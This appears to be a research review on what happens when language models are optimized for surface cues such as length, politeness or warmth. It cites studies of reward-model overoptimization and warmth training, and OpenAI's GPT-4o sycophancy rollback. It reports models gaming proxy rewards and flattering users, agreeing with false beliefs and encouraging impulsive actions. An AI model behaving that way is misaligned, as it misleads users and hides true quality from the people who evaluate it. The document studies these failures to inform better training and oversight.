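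Selecting for polite words can fail in conversation because the count can keep rising after a greeting is as appropriate as it can be. If the draft with the most polite words is chosen from enough drafts, it will be one that says "thank you" 40 times. Dividing by length or capping the count would rule out the most absurd drafts.

The draft with 40 thank-yous combines a large error with poor conduct, and when the two go together, stricter selection can make conduct worse. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which large errors tend to occur where the goal is low. As the threshold on the proxy rises, the expected value of the goal falls toward zero. Surprisingly, it falls faster when huge errors are less common. Doubling the threshold cuts the expected value to a quarter in one version, and to an eighth in a version with fewer huge errors. A developer therefore needs to know which replies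 the monitor overrates and by how much.

Any of these conditions can change. Early chatbots struggled to recall a detail from 40 turns back, but current models do it easily. Recalling such a detail once showed that a system had followed the conversation, but a model may now do it in a reply that makes no other use of what was said earlier.

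## What happened when systems were optimized for surface qualities

No published study seems to have trained a model to satisfy a cue-based monitor of appropriateness and then asked independent people to judge the model's conduct. This would be the obvious test of whether a cue still indicates appropriateness after a model is optimized for it. The Grounded Observer sends drafts back for rewriting but doesn't train the model. The closest experiments rewarded length, warmth, empathy or users' approval, and most of them measured helpfulness or accuracy rather than appropriateness.

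### A reward for length and nothing else

The most direct evidence on a computed cue comes from Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*. They trained a small language model, long since superseded, with a reward that depended only on the number of tokens in its reply:

reward = 1 − |length/target − 1|

With a target of 120 tokens, a 120-token reply scores 1, while replies of 60 or 180 tokens score 0.5. A second term, the KL penalty, discouraged the model from drifting far from the replies it would originally have given.

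For comparison, the team trained the same model in the usual way, with a reward model, a network that has learned to score replies from examples of preferred and rejected ones. They also tried taking the longest of eight replies from the starting model. Twelve simulated judges, built on OpenAI's models, then compared each version's replies with the starting model's. The table shows how often each version won, so 50 percent means no improvement.

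| Method | General questions | Technical questions | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Length reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Length reward without the KL penalty | 53% | 58% | 51% |
| Longest of eight replies | 48% | 57% | 52% |

A reward based only on reply length did as well as one learned from tens of thousands of comparisons. The judges may have favored long replies, but that can't fully explain the result, because the model trained for length won more often with shorter replies than a method that simply picked the longest of eight. In conversation, its replies averaged 98 tokens and won 64 percent of the time, while the longest-of-eight replies averaged 117 tokens and won 52 percent. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty ruled out easy ways of adding length, such as repetition, so the model learned to give more descriptive answers.

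This result shows that optimizing a simple cue doesn't always end badly. But the judges were language models, and they assessed helpfulness. The targets also made replies longer, which would be a mistake in small talk, where people already complained of too much detail. A target of 12 words might suit Alex's robot better, but nobody has tested that.

Training on the learned reward model also largely optimized for length. Answers to general questions grew from 100 to 230 tokens on average. When the team compared replies of similar length from before and after training, only 2 percent of the reward gain remained for general questions, while 27 percent remained for conversation and 53 percent for technical questions.

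### When the score rises and quality falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as developers optimize a language model harder against a learned reward model. Because human ratings would have cost too much, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. It labeled pairs of replies, and they trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimized a language model against the smaller models, either by choosing the best of many drafts or by reinforcement learning, which trains the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. As optimization continued, the smaller models' scores kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and then fell.

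For choosing among *n* drafts, the gold score followed the formula

gold score = *d*(α − β*d*), where *d* = √(log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*)

*d* measures how far the chosen replies have moved from the model's ordinary ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. Suppose quality peaks at 100 drafts, where *d* is 1.90. With 60,000 drafts, the most the team tried, *d* is 3.16 and about 56 percent of the peak gain would remain. Losing all of it would take about five million drafts. Reinforcement learning can move a model much further, but it also had to move the model further to produce the same gain or loss.

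Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated this kind of experiment with newer models and asked how the achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. They found that it grows roughly with

√min(log *M*, *K*)

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is how far the developer allows the model to move. Whichever term is smaller sets the limit. If it is the data, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the gain by only about 41 percent, because the logarithm doubles and √2 is 1.41. Letting the model move further without collecting more comparisons brings no extra gain and risks a loss.

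The same general pattern probably applies to word counts and politeness markers, since the earlier calculations for warmth gave the same rise and fall, but the point where quality turns down does not carry over. A learned reward model takes in the whole reply, so it can start with a stronger link to quality than a count has, but it can also have errors that nobody anticipated. A count is cruder, but a developer can usually guess how a model might inflate it and set a limit in advance. In both studies the "gold" standard was also a model, so neither shows when people would have started to dislike the replies.

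### Training models to sound warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the assistant's replies, with instructions to keep the content the same. The new replies contained more empathy, validation, informal language and words such as "we". The team then trained five models, the largest of which was GPT-4o, on these replies.

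Models optimized for warmth were warmer than the original models, according to both a computed score and human ratings. Their error rates were also higher, by an average of 7.4 percentage points, on questions about trivia, common misconceptions, medicine and conspiracy theories. The gap was 11 points when the user stated a false belief and 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. In one example, a user who feels down says he thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects him, while the warm model sympathizes and agrees.

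Ibrahim and colleagues tested other explanations for the warm models' higher error rates. The warm models gave shorter answers, but adjusting for length only reduced the average effect to 7.0 points. They also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. Those models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so training on these conversations did not by itself cause the increase.

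Shi, Mehreen and colleagues dispute this in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026). They trained three smaller models on a larger set of the same kind of conversations, using either the original replies or versions rewritten to be warmer. Models trained on the original replies often did as badly as those trained on the warm ones, or worse. For example, one model's accuracy on math word problems fell from 82 percent to 55 percent with the original replies and to 59 percent with the warm ones. The researchers blame the mismatch between rambling chat logs and short factual tests.

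The two teams used different controls, which may explain part of the disagreement. The cold replies were fresh rewrites, while Shi and colleagues used old ChatGPT answers as their control, and these may be poor training material whatever their tone. Shi and colleagues' test of agreement with users could also detect almost no harm, because one of the models already agreed with users 96 percent of the time before any training.

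A second experiment in the same paper supports the case against warmth more than its title suggests. The team built 4,803 training examples that matched the tests and wrote the answers in two ways. In one version every answer was warm. In the other the tone depended on the task, so that answers were direct for math, firm with mistaken users, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. Most abilities changed little. The exception was a test of whether models stick to what they believe when a prompt pushes them to say otherwise:

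| Model | Before training | Always warm | Tone matched to task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

This test has only 125 items, so a difference of a few points could be chance. But constant warmth lowered honesty in all three models, by 15 points on average. The two studies suggest that warmth training need not damage a model's general knowledge, but that constant warmth makes a model less likely to stick to the truth under social pressure.

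Ibrahim and colleagues used a computed warmth score, SocioT Warmth, to track training and choose which version of each model to test, but neither team trained a model to maximize such a score. SocioT Warmth uses GPT-2, an old language model, to compare how likely a text is after phrases like "My friend said" and after phrases like "The stranger said".

Shi and colleagues tested this score on pairs of replies that people had rated for empathy. The higher-scoring reply was the one people had rated more empathetic in 31 percent of the pairs, when guessing would give 50 percent. The words "Just OK." scored 0.187, while a reply that sympathized at length and offered to listen scored 0.091. A developer who used the score to choose between such replies would usually send the less empathetic one. Yet the same score rose when whole models became warmer, a change people also perceived. A cue can therefore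 detect an average change between two versions of a model and still be worse than chance at ranking individual replies.

### Rewards for empathy and emotion

Other developers have used reinforcement learning to raise empathy directly. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, through conversations with simulated users. Each user was a language model with a persona, a goal and a hidden intention, and it updated an emotion score from 0 to 100 after every reply. The final score was the reward. On a benchmark that used the same simulator, the model's score rose from 13.3 to 79.2, while its math and programming scores barely changed. It also praised users more often. The same trained model scored 59.6 when tested on more reserved simulated users.

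Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PERM*, later put this model through a different benchmark, EQ-Bench3, in which a language model judges emotional intelligence in difficult social situations. They compared it with other ways of training the same base model:

| Training | Warmth (out of 20) | Overall (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.4 | 60.1 |
| None, best score from eight runs | 11.0 | 61.6 |
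| Empathy classifier as reward | 11.2 | 59.7 |
| Simulated user's emotion as reward (RLVER) | 11.5 | 61.8 |
| PERM | 12.7 | 66.6 |

RLVER training raised the score by 66 points on the original benchmark and by 1.7 points on this one. The scales differ, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. But running the untrained model eight times and keeping its best score gave almost the same improvement on this benchmark, so the RLVER gain there could be noise. The classifier, a small network that scores replies for empathy, is closer to a cue-based monitor than the other rewards are. Training on it raised warmth but slightly lowered the overall score.

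PERM did better. Its reward uses the harmonic mean of three scores from a language model: how well the assistant understood the user, how well it expressed that understanding, and how the user would probably receive the reply. A low score reduces the harmonic mean more than it reduces an ordinary average. If the scores are 1, 1 and 0.25, the average is 0.75 but the harmonic mean is 3/(1 + 1 + 4), or 0.5. A separate penalty applies to replies that are wordy, repetitive or flattering.

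In a blinded study, people preferred PERM's replies about 70 percent of the time. This is the clearest case in which training on empathy scores led to an improvement that independent human judges also saw, although the study measured which replies they preferred, not which were more appropriate.

Comparing two sympathetic replies also would not have shown those judges whether the model had become worse at other things, such as trivia. Shi and colleagues trained the same base model with PERM's published code and data, using a different model to compute the reward. The model's score for empathy in counseling rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5, but its accuracy on trivia fell from 35 to 29 percent and its honesty under pressure from 26 to 20 percent. They ran the experiment only once, and the drop in honesty is small enough to be due to chance.

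A reward can also go wrong when it is based on replies without their context. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Echo-N1*, trained a reward model to tell human replies from machine ones. When they trained it on isolated replies, it relied on style, which led to text that sounded human but didn't make sense in context. They then added whole conversations to the training data, including some in which they had swapped the user's last message for one from another conversation. A monitor that reads only the reply and counts casual phrases would likely fail in the same way as the original reward model.

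### The GPT-4o rollback

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

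Before the release, the automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but the release process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response than to the testers' concerns and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

The account is candid, but it is weak evidence about causes. OpenAI calls it an early assessment, reports no experiment that removed only the thumbs-up reward, and gives no figures for how much sycophancy rose. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

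A thumbs-up is a person's overall judgment, so the episode is weak evidence of what happens when a developer optimizes for word count. But a developer who chooses cues because they predict users' approval could end up rewarding flattery in the same way.

### Remedies and what they cost

Researchers have measured length correction more than any other remedy. Singhal and colleagues tried several changes to training with a learned reward model. The table shows the average length of the outputs in tokens and how often the simulated judges preferred them to outputs from standard training. A figure below 50 percent means the change did worse than standard training.

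| Change to training | General questions | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 230 tokens | 94 tokens |
| Rescale the rewards | 128 tokens, 49% | 82 tokens, 41% |
| Stronger KL penalty | 120 tokens, 45% | 97 tokens, 43% |
| Leave out long replies | 127 tokens, 48% | training failed |
| Subtract a penalty for length | training failed | 72 tokens, 44% |

For general questions, rescaling the rewards nearly halved the length of replies with almost no downside. In conversation, every change that worked at all did worse than standard training, though judges who favor long replies would exaggerate the gap. Balancing the preference data, so that the longer reply was no more likely to be preferred, removed the link between length and reward for general questions. But it cut the reward model's accuracy from 61.5 to 52.6 percent, barely above guessing. Augmenting the data worked better,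 roughly halving the link without reducing accuracy.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. A correction for reply length did not stop quality from falling under heavy optimization, and it may have made the fall worse.

Matching warmth to the situation also has measured benefits. When Shi and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to be warm in every reply, its trivia score fell from 73 to 62 percent, perhaps partly because the test required exact wording. Telling it to be warm only about emotional topics brought the score to 75 percent. However, the model applied this instruction too broadly, and its empathy score in counseling fell from its original 3.67 to 3.35 out of 5.

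Evaluation by people or benchmarks that had no part in training doesn't itself improve a model, but it can show when a gain isn't a real improvement, as EQ-Bench3 did for the emotion reward. It is useful only for the behavior it examines, and only if someone acts on the results. OpenAI's expert testers provided this kind of evaluation, but the company overruled them.

Combined measures have a mixed record. PERM beat every single-score method in its comparison, though its reward also differed from theirs in other ways. A harmonic mean protects only the qualities it includes, and factual recall was not one of them. Adding a measure can also do harm, if OpenAI is right that the thumbs-up reward diluted a better one. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a user may want reassurance first and practical advice later in a conversation, while most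 empathy rewards keep the same criteria throughout.

The length reward is the best evidence for capped targets, since it stopped increasing once a reply reached its target. The cap was not enough by itself. Without the KL penalty, the win rate in conversation fell from 64 to 51 percent, and replies averaged 163 tokens against a target of 120. But Gao and colleagues found that, with a learned reward model, the same penalty was no better than stopping training early. *Echo-N1* used another kind of cap, giving the same full reward to every reply that beat a mediocre reference answer, however large the margin. It combined this with many other changes, so the cap's own effect is unclear.

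The evidence for periodically collecting new human ratings is mostly indirect. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance, and that more data raised the gold score and delayed its decline. The formula from Aouad and colleagues implies that each further gain requires many times more comparisons, but it assumes that developers choose the comparisons without knowing which replies will turn out well. Rating the optimized model's own replies as training continues would cover the strange cases that optimization produces, so it might help more than the formula suggests. Neither study tested this, and both used a model in place of human raters. The choice of raters also matters, since the users who tried OpenAI's update before its release gave new human feedback and seemed to like the update.
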